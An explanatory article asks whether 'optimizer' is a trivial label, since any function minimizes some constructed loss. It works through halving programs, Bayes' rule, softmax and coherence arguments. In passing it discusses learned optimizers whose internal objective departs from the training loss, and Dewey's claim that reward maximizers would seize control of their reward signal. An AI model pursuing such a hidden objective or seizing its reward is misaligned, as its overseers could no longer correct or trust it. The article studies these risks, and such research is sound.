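# The objection that every computation minimizes some loss

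## Minimizing, searching and inferring

An optimizer is a system that looks for the best option by some standard, as a route planner does when it compares journey times. According to the objection that every computation minimizes some loss, this definition excludes nothing. Whatever a system does, someone can write down a standard by which that was the best option, so a pocket calculator seems to qualify as well as the route planner. The argument comes up in the theory of agents and in research on AI safety, where people want to know whether an AI system that gives good answers searched for them or computed them in some other way.

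### Losses and minimizers

A *loss*, or *objective*, is a function that gives each possible output a number, with lower numbers for better outputs. Writers on machine learning also call it a cost function. Economists tend to reverse the sign and call the result a *utility*, so the output with the lowest loss has the highest utility. A standard example, which Hanada (2026) uses early in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, is fitting a curve to measurements. The loss of each candidate curve is the sum of the squared differences between the measured values and the values on the curve.

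The *minimizer* of a loss is the output at which the loss is lowest, however it was found. A student who copies the right curve from a neighbour has the minimizer without having computed any squared gaps. A *minimization process* is a procedure that uses the loss to find a low-loss output, for instance by evaluating the loss at several points or following its slope downhill. *Search* means finding an output by generating candidates, scoring them and choosing among them by score.

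Gradient descent is the minimization process behind most of modern machine learning. Hanada explains it with a ball on a dark hillside, where the height of the ground is the loss. Someone who cannot see the valley lets the ball roll a little way, stops it, and repeats this until the ground is flat. Mathematically, one starts from some value x and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the slope at x. The multiplier is called the step size, or learning rate, and if it is small enough, each step lowers the loss. The ball may stop in a hollow that is not the lowest point, so in general the method finds only a local minimum.

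### Four programs that halve a number

Four small programs illustrate the difference between a minimizer and a minimization process. Each takes an even number b from 0 to 20 and returns b/2.

1. The *table* holds 11 stored answers, one for each permitted b, and returns the entry for the b it receives.
2. The *division* divides b by 2.
3. The *scoring loop* goes through the whole numbers x from 0 to 10, computes x² − bx for each, and keeps the x with the lowest score.
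4. The *descent* runs gradient descent on x² − bx, starting from x = 0 with step size 0.25.

When b = 6, the scoring loop computes x² − 6x and gets 0, −5, −8, −9 and −8 for x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The scores keep rising to 40 at x = 10, so the loop returns 3.

The descent uses the slope of the loss, which is 2x − b. A step of size 0.25 replaces x with x − 0.25(2x − b), which simplifies to x/2 + b/4. With b = 6 the sequence runs 0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3, with each step halving the remaining distance. The sequence never reaches 3 exactly, so the program stops after twenty steps and rounds to the nearest whole number. Twenty steps are more than enough. Even for b = 20, where the descent starts 10 away from the answer, five steps bring it within 0.32.

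Both programs end up at b/2 for every b because the loss x² − bx equals (x − b/2)² − b²/4. The squared term is never negative and is zero only at x = b/2, so the loss is lowest there. For b = 6, the lowest loss is −9, at x = 3, which matches the loop's result.

All four programs agree on all 11 inputs, so all four outputs minimize x² − bx. But only the scoring loop and the descent use that loss, and neither can run without the formula in its code. A programmer could write the table or the division without ever thinking of x² − bx. Someone who can only enter b and read the answer can't tell which of the four programs is running, except perhaps by timing it.

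### Inference

*Inference* is computing what the evidence supports. The result is typically a probability distribution over hypotheses, which assigns a probability to each one. The probabilities before taking the evidence into account are the *prior*, and the probabilities afterward are the *posterior*. Under Bayes' rule, each hypothesis's prior probability is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior probabilities, which add up to 1.

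Hanada gives a numerical example of this, in which a suspicious coin lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The probability of that result is about 0.0011 for a fair coin and about 0.243 for a loaded coin that lands heads 85 per cent of the time. If these are the only two hypotheses and they start out equally probable, the posterior probability that the coin is loaded is about 99.6 per cent. If loaded coins are rare, and the prior probability is only 1 per cent, the same tosses raise it to about 69 per cent.

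The calculation goes through both hypotheses and keeps both in the output, each with its weight. Maximum likelihood, another statistical method, picks the single heads probability that would make the observed tosses most probable, here 17/20. This is optimization in the plain sense of finding the top of a curve. Statistics therefore seems to contain both kinds of calculation, and working statisticians can easily tell them apart.

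### Networks and their training

A neural network is a large formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The oldest kind of unit, the perceptron, outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 1.5, a perceptron outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 in the other three cases. Engineers call this a NAND gate and can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. As Hanada points out, a network can therefore carry out anything that one can program on a computer, which includes all four ways of halving a number.

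Training sets the weights of a modern network, usually by gradient descent or a variant of it, and the loss used in training scores a whole setting of the weights at once. To train a network to halve numbers, one could pair each of the 11 even numbers from 0 to 20 with its half, and take as the loss the sum of the squared differences between the network's answers and the right ones. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, which everyone would count as minimization.

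When training ends, the weights stay fixed. If the finished network receives a 6 and returns a 3, its weights might amount to a table, a division, or a loop that tries out candidates against its own loss, which no programmer wrote. The training loss cannot distinguish between these programs, because it depends only on the answers, and each of these programs would get a loss of zero.

### The objection

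The objection starts from the table, whose outputs minimize x² − bx exactly as the scoring loop's do, although the table's code contains no loss. For any program, we can define a loss that is 0 for the output the program gives and 1 for every other output, and the program's output will always minimize that loss. So if an optimizer is anything whose outputs minimize a loss, every program is an optimizer, including the division as well as the descent. The same argument applies to inference, since a posterior is also an output and there is a loss that is lowest at it. The difference between inferring an answer and searching for one would then lie only in how we describe the system, not in the system itself.

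People who work on definitions of optimization know this problem well. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what makes something an agent), lists it under "trivial optimization targets" and compares it to the familiar point that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. The page does not treat the objection as a serious threat, but it says that a good definition has to resolve it and acknowledges that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted yet.

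### What hangs on it

Whether a computation is minimizing a loss hardly matters for a program that halves numbers. It matters more for a network whose makers do not know what they have trained. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the word *mesa-optimizer*, or more plainly *learned optimizer*, for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process when it is used. They define an optimizer by what goes on inside it, and they worry that a learned optimizer may have an objective that fits the training loss on the training data but departs from it elsewhere. Their toy case is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might still go to the door, or it might go to the red objects just as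 competently.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the first author, gave the reason for looking inside a model. He argued that a model with an internal objective and a model with a collection of rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and then generalize very differently. The four programs do this on a small scale. For half of 22, which is outside the range they were written for, the table has no entry, the division and the descent return 11, and the scoring loop returns 10 because its candidates stop there. If every program is an optimizer by definition, then every network contains a learned optimizer, and the question Hubinger and his co-authors raise has the same useless answer each time.

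Researchers treat whether a network internally optimizes a goal as a question with a real answer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that it extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, abandons paths that run into obstacles, and lets the stronger of two conflicting paths suppress the weaker. They conclude from this that learned optimizers exist, but say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

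The evidence on language models is thinner. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models of the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, internal features that represent "accountant" help cause the model to choose "an" over "a" before the noun appears, and switching such features off makes it worse at choosing "an". On rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where in a model such planning information is located as the model produces text. Activating a word before its turn does not amount to a search, which would require comparing rival words, so such a finding bears on the question only if one distinguishes early activation from search.

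A proposal for safer AI also depends on this distinction. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue for a "Scientist AI" that only infers. They reason that a system trained to approximate a posterior does not select its outputs to bring anything about. But its training minimizes a loss, and the posterior is the minimizer. If a system counted as an optimizer whenever its outputs minimized some loss, the proposed predictor would be one from the start, and would fit the description more fully as its predictions improved.

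## How any function can be written as the minimizer of a loss

The first step of the objection, that the outputs of every program minimize some loss, is a theorem with a very short proof. Let f be any function, x an input and y a possible output, and define the loss

L(x, y) = 0 if y = f(x), and L(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

For any function f, we can define a loss L(x, y) that is 0 when y = f(x) and 1 otherwise. For each input x, f(x) is then the only output y that minimizes L.

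A loss like this, built from the system's own behaviour, is a *trivial loss*. The proof needs only that f has exactly one output for each input. The function need not be smooth, useful, computable or correct. Suppose a typing error makes the table return 0 for b = 14, where it should return 7. The faulty table's trivial loss for b = 14 is 0 at the wrong answer and 1 at the right one, so the table still minimizes its own trivial loss, as every system does.

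### Other losses that fit everything

The 0-or-1 loss is flat except at a single point, so gradient descent can't use it to find f(x). When the outputs are numbers, gradient descent can instead use the squared distance L(x, y) = (y − f(x))². This loss is also zero at y = f(x) and positive everywhere else, and the sign of its slope, 2(y − f(x)), shows whether y is above or below f(x).

For the function that halves b, the squared distance from a candidate x to the correct output is (x − b/2)². This equals x² − bx plus b²/4, which is the same for every candidate, so gradient descent takes the same steps on both losses. But a programmer can write x² − bx without knowing how to halve a number, whereas (x − b/2)² contains the answer. This example will be a problem for one of the replies to the objection.

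Engineers sometimes deliberately define part of a neural network by a loss. *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019) distinguishes an imperative node, which computes its output from an explicit formula, from a declarative node, whose output is defined as the solution of an optimization problem without specifying how to find it. An imperative node that computes f(x) becomes declarative if its output is redefined as the y that minimizes (y − f(x))². The rewritten node computes the same function, and the obvious way to solve its optimization problem is to evaluate f.

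If a program's outputs are random, the loss has to score the whole distribution of outputs rather than single answers. Suppose a variant of the division program also accepts odd numbers and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to round up or down, so that for b = 7 it returns 3 or 4. If a loss on single answers is lower for 3, it is best to answer 3 every time, and if it is equal for both, a biased coin does as well as a fair one. A common choice of loss on distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a candidate distribution q from the system's own distribution p. This is the sum of q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) over all the outputs y that q can produce, and it is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the fair coin has a divergence of 0, a program that answers 3 nine times out of ten has about 0.37, and one that always answers 3 has about 0.69. Alternatively, one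 can treat the coin toss as a second input. The output is then fixed once b and the toss are known, so the 0-or-1 loss works again.

The last and simplest variant is a constant loss. Let L(x, y) be 0 for all inputs and outputs. Every output is then a minimizer, so every function minimizes this loss, even two functions that never agree. Unlike the 0-or-1 loss, the constant loss doesn't single out f. But if "minimizes a loss" means only that no other output has a lower loss, the constant loss alone is enough to prove the theorem.

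### Agents and their histories

Daniel Dewey extended the construction to agents in a draft of his paper *Learning What to Value*, which was in circulation by April 2011. An agent acts many times and observes something of the world in between, so its input at each step is its whole history of actions and observations. Dewey compared two designs for highly intelligent agents. A reward maximizer tries to get as much as possible of an external reward signal, while the other design scores whole histories with its own utility function. In an appendix, Dewey argued that reward maximizers would behave badly once they were intelligent enough, because they would seize control of the signal. Welch and Tyler (2011) discussed the draft in a newsgroup that month. Curt Welch agreed with the appendix, although he complained that Dewey ignored the research on reinforcement learning.

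Dewey wrote that it would have been convenient to find a similar behaviour pattern for agents of the second design, but there is none, because every agent can be written in that form. Given any agent A, he assigned a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this utility acts exactly as A does at every step. Dewey concluded that knowing an agent can be written in the second form gives no information about how it behaves, not that all agents are alike.

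In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents with rewards learned from human feedback. They used the same construction to argue that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend. If H is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, and any optimal agent will then stay within H. They call this example trivial and turn to the questions it leaves open, such as whether a model could represent this reward function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

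The details of the construction matter more for agents than for functions. Take a program that has a list of ten questions and a rule to answer two of them, then switch itself off at the third step. If something prevented the shutdown, it would answer the rest. Suppose the utility function adds 1 for every step at which the action matches the rule, given the history so far. The program scores 3 by following its rule. An agent that skipped the shutdown would miss a point at the third step but gain one at each of the seven steps after it, for a total of 9, so the program does not maximize this utility. Leike and colleagues' version avoids the problem because a history that has left H stays outside it. An agent that skips the shutdown then scores only 2, and the program's 3 is the maximum.

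Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its *behavioral objective*. Following Leike and colleagues, they formally define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They write that arguably every system has a behavioral objective, including bricks and bottle caps, but a brick's might just be 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others. They consider it neither interesting nor useful to know that a system optimizes such an objective. The constant loss fits the brick's behaviour just as perfectly, so behaviour alone doesn't determine which objective to recover, and "perfect" recovery must include a rule for choosing between the objectives that fit. They distinguish the behavioral objective from a learned optimizer's *mesa-objective*,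 which is the objective the model actively uses to compute its outputs.

The best-known use of the construction is Rohin Shah's 2018 argument that an agent can maximize expected utility without pursuing goals in the world. Many people had inferred that very capable agents would pursue such goals, with the dangers this brings, from what writers on AI safety call coherence arguments. These arguments start from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money to anyone who notices. Someone who would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana ends up with the original banana and three pennies fewer. They conclude that a very capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would look to us as though it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Shah pointed out that any agent, even a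 robot that only twitches, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the agent takes after each history and 0 to the alternatives. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the general consequence that no observed history of behaviour is evidence of incoherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

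### The objection in premises

With the theorem in hand, the objection has a simple form:

1. Every function minimizes some loss.
2. Whatever outputs the minimizer of some loss is an optimizer.
3. So everything that computes a function is an optimizer.
4. A label that is true of everything distinguishes nothing.
5. So "optimizer" distinguishes nothing, and there is no difference between a system that searches for its answers and one that infers them.

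Premise 1 is beyond dispute. Premise 4 is nearly as certain, but it holds only for the bare label "optimizer". Everything on a kitchen scale has a mass, and the scale is still useful because the masses differ. Similarly, if everything is an optimizer, we could still compare systems by what they optimize or how well they do it. These comparisons are uninformative when the losses are trivial, because every system optimizes its own trivial loss perfectly, and stating that loss only repeats what the system does.

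Only premise 2 is still in dispute, and it has some support. Economists ascribe utility functions to shoppers based on what they buy, without any theory of what happens in their heads. The four halving programs also behave alike, so if "optimizer" describes a kind of behaviour, either all four are optimizers or none is.

But a behavioural definition can be stricter than premise 2. It could require the outputs to minimize one particular loss, which the observer names before seeing them. Many systems would then fail. If the named loss were x² − bx, for example, a program that returns b/3 would fail, and so would the table with the typing error. Every system qualifies under premise 2 only because it allows any loss, including one that the observer makes up afterwards from the outputs. Hubinger and colleagues, who define an optimizer by its inner workings, reject even the stricter behavioural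 definition.

Shah's argument is the objection in reverse. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, reduces it to two claims: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but criticizes Shah for overlooking an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. Someone who raises the objection combines the same theorem with premise 2 and concludes that everything is an optimizer. Shah combines the theorem with the claim that some systems have no goals, and concludes that the counterpart of premise 2 for goals is false. Both rely on the theorem, so it cannot settle which of them is right. The choice depends on whether one is more confident that premise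 2 is true or that some systems optimize nothing. Premise 2 is a proposed definition, and a list of 11 stored answers is a very clear case of something that does not optimize, so it seems more reasonable to give up the definition.

Someone who favors premise 2 could fairly answer that this is only an intuition about tables. Two further replies are attempts to explain what is wrong with the trivial loss itself.

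### A loss that does no work

The first reply is that the trivial loss can't help find the output, because one must already have that output, f(x), to score a candidate.

Dewey's construction turns the division program into a second program, the *wrapper*. For b = 6, the wrapper first divides 6 by 2 and gets 3. It then compares each of the 11 candidates from 0 to 10 with that 3, assigning a loss of 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Finally, it finds the lowest loss in 10 comparisons and returns 3. This takes 1 + 11 + 10 = 22 operations. The division program performs only the first, and the other 21 cannot change the result.

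Readers of Dewey's draft argued about this on the forum LessWrong. One reader maintained that every computable agent has a utility function, since one can always build a utility maximizer that does the same things. A critic answered that such a maximizer simulates the original agent to choose an action, labels that action with a utility of 1, and then picks it, so the labelling plays no part in the decision. He compared the utility function to the target of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints the bullseye around the hole. The first reader replied that the labelling and the final choice were necessary, because without them the machine would not be a utility maximizer and the proof would fail.

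Each of them is right about a different machine. Dewey's maximizer assigns utilities to its actions and picks the action with the highest, so it is a maximizer in that limited sense. The agent it imitates need not do either. Dewey proved that for every agent there is a maximizer that behaves the same way, whereas premise 2 requires the agent itself to be an optimizer. Putting a scoring loop around a division program makes a new program and doesn't show that the original contained such a loop.

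Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, took the same view for practical reasons. They write about fairness in algorithms and argue that no single number can capture what people owe each other. An opponent could object that whatever people do maximizes the function with value 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else. Kloumann and Tygert exclude such functions at the outset, arguing that an objective defined by the results of its own optimization is useless and that nobody can optimize it in a useful sense. Later they compare such an objective to "survival of the fittest" when "the fittest" is defined as whatever survives.

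If someone deletes the loss from the code, the wrapper still has the 3 from its opening division, but the scoring loop from the running example has 11 candidates and no basis for choosing among them. Wasted effort is not the problem with the wrapper, because the scoring loop is even slower. Computing x² − bx takes two multiplications and a subtraction, so 11 candidates need 33 operations, and the 10 comparisons bring the total to 43.

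This reply has a gap, because a trivial loss can sometimes be evaluated without computing f(x). A number y is half of b exactly when 2y = b, so the trivial loss of the division program can be written as 0 if 2y = b and 1 otherwise. Evaluating it this way only requires doubling y. A program that doubled 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reached b would be doing a real, if inefficient, search, and its loss would equal the trivial loss at every point. The two versions of the squared-distance loss are another example of one loss that can be computed in two ways.

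Leike and colleagues rely on this kind of gap when they assume that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Their example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed one is quick. A loss of 0 for valid round trips and 1 for everything else is therefore a good guide for a search, although it is just as flat as the trivial loss.

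So whether a loss is idle depends on how it is computed, not just on which numbers it assigns to outputs. For every function f, the theorem guarantees a loss whose formula contains f. For some functions, the same loss can also be computed with a formula that doesn't contain f. For others, such as a table of 11 numbers drawn at random, there is no reason to expect such a formula. The reply still undermines premise 2, because the theorem alone doesn't show that a system uses a loss, or even that it could. But the reply doesn't rule out that some system searches with a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1.

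### Fixing the losses in advance

The second reply is about the order of the proof, in which we start with f and then choose a loss that f minimizes. If we have to say in advance which losses are allowed, f may not minimize any of them.

The most drastic restriction is that the loss may not depend on the input. A loss with a single lowest point then has the same minimizer for every input, so only constant functions can qualify. This restriction is too strict. The loss x² − bx contains the input b, so the scoring loop would be excluded along with the table.

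A more reasonable rule lets the input determine which options are available but requires each option to have the same loss for every input. Suppose someone chooses A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. If the chosen option must always have the lower loss, then L(A) < L(B), L(B) < L(C) and L(C) < L(A). Together these imply L(A) < L(A), which is impossible. No strict ranking fits these choices, so under this rule the first premise of the objection is false.

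The restriction rules out some patterns of choice even with three options. There are three pairs, and choosing one option from each gives eight possible patterns. Six of these correspond to the six strict rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns but only 3,628,800 rankings, so fewer than one pattern in nine million minimizes a strict loss of this kind.

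A sceptic on LessWrong used the same cycle against Dewey's proof. He described a machine that receives one of three messages, each offering a pair of options, and chooses in a circle. No utilities for A, B and C reproduce its behaviour. He admitted that utilities for combinations of a message and an option would, since choosing A over B could then have a different value from choosing A over C. But he said this just moves the machine's decision rule into the utility function. The defender of Dewey's proof answered that utility functions have to depend on circumstances anyway, because someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may prefer a jam one next. The defender is right that some dependence is needed, since a loss that depends only on the option chosen can't represent even a wish for a change. But if losses can depend on everything, some loss will fit any behaviour. The reply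 therefore needs a class of losses between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't specify where to draw the line.

If ties are allowed, a loss with L(A) = L(B) = L(C) makes all three choices in the cycle minimizers again. This is the constant loss from before, and it restores the first premise without any dependence on the input. Banning ties would exclude this loss, but ordinary optimizers also encounter ties. A route planner that finds two equally fast routes has to return one of them, perhaps the first in its list, and it is still optimizing when it does.

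Even with ties, though, some behavior minimizes no allowed loss, provided that something always affects the loss. Suppose each option is a fruit and a number of pennies, and every allowed loss is lower when there are more pennies and the fruit is the same. There may be any number of ties between different fruits. The person who pays for swaps starts with a banana and three pennies, and moves to an apple and two, a cherry and one, and finally a banana and none. If each move minimizes the loss, no step raises it, so the loss for a banana with no pennies is no higher than for a banana with three. But every allowed loss is strictly higher for the banana with no pennies, so these moves cannot all minimize the same allowed loss. Ties therefore save the objection only if a loss may have the same value for every option.

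Describing the options in more detail, which philosophers call fine individuation, also gets around the restriction without changing its wording. An apple chosen over a banana then counts as a different option from an apple chosen over a cherry, and an apple on Monday as a different option from one on Tuesday. No option appears twice, so no behaviour could form a cycle. The loss again depends on the input, because the input is now part of the description of the options.

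Shah and his critics disagreed over a restriction of this kind. Several critics objected that coherence arguments were always about utilities over states of the world at a given moment, not over whole histories. On that reading, an agent that pays to go round in circles is making a mistake, since it returns to the same state with less money, whereas an agent with utilities over histories may value the trip itself. Shah accepted that the restriction changes the conclusion, but insisted that it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the mathematics. He also doubted that it would be enough, because a fully detailed description of a state can include records of the past, so the restriction only has force if the descriptions are coarse. Defenders of the coherence arguments have since justified the assumption by arguing that developers train AI systems by grading the outcomes they bring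 about, and that such training would eliminate a preference for going in circles. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how people build these systems, and it would have to be established separately for each kind of system.

Researchers study restrictions on the form of a loss in their own right. According to the reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) examines whether this is true, and neither simply confirms nor simply refutes it. If a reward could be any function of the entire history, Dewey's construction would have settled the question for behaviour in a line or two.

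The running example shows how much a restriction can exclude. If only losses of the form x² − cbx are allowed, where c is a fixed number and x can be any number, the minimizer is cb/2. Each of the roughly 285 billion functions from the 11 permitted inputs to the whole numbers from 0 to 10 minimizes its own trivial loss, but only two minimize a loss of this form: halving (c = 1) and the function that returns 0 for every input (c = 0). An observer who sees a program turn 6 into 3 can infer that c must be 1 and predict that 14 will give 7. The table with the typing error returns 0 for 14, which tells the observer that no loss of this form fits it.

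## Ordinary computations that minimize a natural loss

The trivial loss is easy to criticize because someone has to build it from the system's own outputs. A stronger form of the objection uses a *natural loss*, which people can state and have a use for without knowing what the system outputs. Travel time is a natural loss for a route planner. Many computations that nobody would call a search also minimize natural losses. Such a loss could guide a search, and people can state it before seeing the outputs, so this form of the objection can't be answered by denying either point.

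### The mean

The mean of 2, 3 and 7 is 4. Suppose we represent all three with one number m, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences, (2 − m)² + (3 − m)² + (7 − m)². This equals 3(m − 4)² + 14, so it is smallest when m is the mean, 4. This is the loss from curve fitting, with the candidate curves restricted to flat lines.

A program that computes the mean adds the numbers and divides by three, without calculating any squared differences. The claim that it minimizes squared error still has content, because it could have been false. The same claim about the sum of the absolute differences is false, because the median, 3, minimizes that sum, giving 5 where the mean gives 6.

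The regrouped formula, 3(m − 4)² + 14, contains the answer, 4, but the original doesn't, as with the two forms of the halving loss. Removing the constants 3 and 14 leaves a trivial loss without changing the ranking of candidates, so a natural loss and a trivial one can rank all candidates identically.

### Parts of a neural network

Many modern networks use ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the non-negative number with the smallest squared distance from the input. For an input of −2, the squared distance to y is (y + 2)², which is lowest at y = 0 among the non-negative numbers. For an input of 3, the nearest non-negative number is 3 itself.

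Combettes and Pesquet (2018) showed in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* that many other activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions in a network's units) are also *proximity operators*. A proximity operator takes an input x and returns the y that minimizes φ(y) + ½(x − y)², where φ is a penalty on the output and the squared term grows as y moves away from x. For the ReLU, the penalty is 0 on the non-negative numbers and infinite on the negative ones. Combettes and Pesquet proved that a function from numbers to numbers is the proximity operator of some convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) penalty with its lowest point at 0 if and only if it never decreases, is never steeper than slope 1, and returns 0 for an input of 0.

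Unlike the theorem about trivial losses, this one excludes some functions. It excludes the perceptron because its output jumps from 0 to 1, and a unit that doubles its input because it is too steep. It also excludes GELU, an activation function common in language models, because its output falls and then rises as its input increases.

Not every penalty that the theorem supplies is natural, however, and naturalness seems to be a matter of degree. One can derive the penalty from the activation function, because the penalty's slope at y is the input that produces y, minus y. For the ReLU, the penalty is a constraint that anyone could have stated in advance. For an activation function based on the arctangent, the penalty combines the logarithm of a cosine with a squared term, and it's hard to see why anyone would minimize that except to get the arctangent back.

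Softmax is a clearer case. It turns a list of scores into probabilities, and language models use it to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities for those words. If option i has score sᵢ, its probability is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all options j. Scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.731 and 0.269. Among all distributions, this one maximizes the expected score plus the *entropy*, which is the sum of −p ln p over the options. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally probable. In this example, the softmax probabilities give a total of 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313. Putting all the probability on the better option gives 1 + 0 = 1, and an even split gives 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193.

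Someone who had never heard of softmax could choose this objective to get high scores without committing entirely to one option. Combettes and Pesquet derive softmax, shifted by a constant, as a proximity operator whose penalty contains the negative entropy. Entropy also explains the complicated penalty they give for the hyperbolic tangent, because the hyperbolic tangent of x is the difference between the two probabilities that softmax assigns to the scores x and −x.

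A network may not minimize a natural loss even if each of its parts does. Combettes and Pesquet studied this in trained networks. When the same group of layers keeps repeating and the weights meet certain conditions, the output settles at a point that the group leaves unchanged. They found that this point does not, in general, solve a minimization problem.

Each layer in a loop can minimize its own loss without the loop minimizing the sum of those losses. Suppose layer A always returns 0. Layer B takes A's output and returns the nearest number between −5 and 5, which is also 0. Layer C takes B's output but always returns 4, which goes back to A. Each layer minimizes the squared distance between its input and its output, given the outputs it is permitted (only 0 for A and only 4 for C). The squared distances for B, C and A add up to 0 + 16 + 16 = 32, but if B returned 2 instead, they would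 add up to 4 + 4 + 16 = 24.

The example rules out only one loss for the loop, the sum of the squared distances. Combettes and Pesquet cite a much more general result about loops of three or more layers, each of which returns the nearest point in some convex set. The result is that no single function, chosen before the sets, gives the right answer for every choice of sets. Any given loop still has a loss that fits it, because the trivial loss always does. They also identify special cases in which the settled output is a minimizer, such as some two-layer loops in which the second layer uses the first layer's weights in reverse. So the stronger objection applies to many components of a network, but doesn't automatically apply to the whole network.

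### Bayes' rule

For the difference between inference and search, Bayes' rule is the most important case. Let p(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, p(e|h) the probability of the evidence under h, and q any candidate distribution over the hypotheses. The *variational free energy* of q is

F(q) = Σ q(h) ln [ q(h) / ( p(h) p(e|h) ) ],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. The posterior is the q with the lowest F.

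Suppose two hypotheses each have a prior probability of 0.5, and the evidence has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.4 and 0.1, so the posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. F is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior and a misfit term, which is the average of −ln p(e|h) under q.

| Candidate q | Divergence from prior | Misfit to evidence | F |
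|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 (the prior) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 (the posterior) | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 / 0 (certainty) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Ignoring the evidence and jumping to certainty happen to give the same value of F here, and the posterior gives a lower value than these or any other candidate. This is because F(q) equals the divergence of q from the posterior minus ln p(e). The term −ln p(e), which is 0.693 here, is the same for every q, and the divergence is zero only at the posterior.

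As with the mean, the natural loss equals a trivial one plus a constant. But evaluating F takes only the prior and the likelihoods, not the posterior. This makes F useful when there are too many hypotheses to sum over, because statisticians can still look for a q that makes F low. F is also the softmax objective with its sign reversed. If each hypothesis h has the score ln(p(h) p(e|h)), then −F is the expected score plus the entropy of q. The softmax of the scores ln 0.4 and ln 0.1 is 0.8 and 0.2.

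Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, derived Bayes' rule from a principle about information. He treated the prior and the likelihood as inputs, and the posterior and the overall probability of the data as outputs. His criterion was the information in the outputs minus the information in the inputs, which equals F(q) + ln p(e). In the example, this is 0.223 at the prior and 0 at the posterior. Zellner called Bayes' rule 100 per cent efficient because it neither loses nor adds information.

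In a comment printed by the journal, Solomon Kullback pointed out that the criterion is just the divergence of q from the Bayesian posterior, so its minimum is obvious and Zellner's derivation unnecessary. In effect, Kullback rewrote the natural loss as the trivial one. Zellner replied that he had kept the longer proof because it generalizes. For instance, giving the prior and the likelihood different weights changes the criterion and leads to a rule other than Bayes'. This is a good reason to call Zellner's criterion natural, because a loss that someone can alter to derive new rules does more than restate the old one.

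José Bernardo doubted that Zellner's measure of the information in a likelihood was the right one. He suggested treating inference as a decision in which the statistician chooses a distribution, and the utility depends on the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. Bayes' rule maximizes expected utility under this scoring rule and many others. Zellner insisted that this was a fundamentally different result, because his own was about "information processing, not utility-maximizing behavior". His position is consistent, because showing that a criterion is lowest at the posterior doesn't imply that a person or machine applying Bayes' rule is pursuing that criterion. E. T. Jaynes, another commentator, expected that Bayes' rule would turn out to have several such optimality properties. If so, even someone who considers only natural losses can't tell from the rule alone which one it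 is meant to minimize.

### Least action

A well-known example from physics is Hamilton's principle, usually called the principle of least action. The *action* of a path is the moving object's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, totaled over time. The principle compares the action of the path an object takes with that of other paths that have the same start, end and duration. Holme's *The eureka fallacy of optimization* describes it as an equivalent reformulation of Newtonian mechanics, so physicists did not devise the action to fit one particular object's motion.

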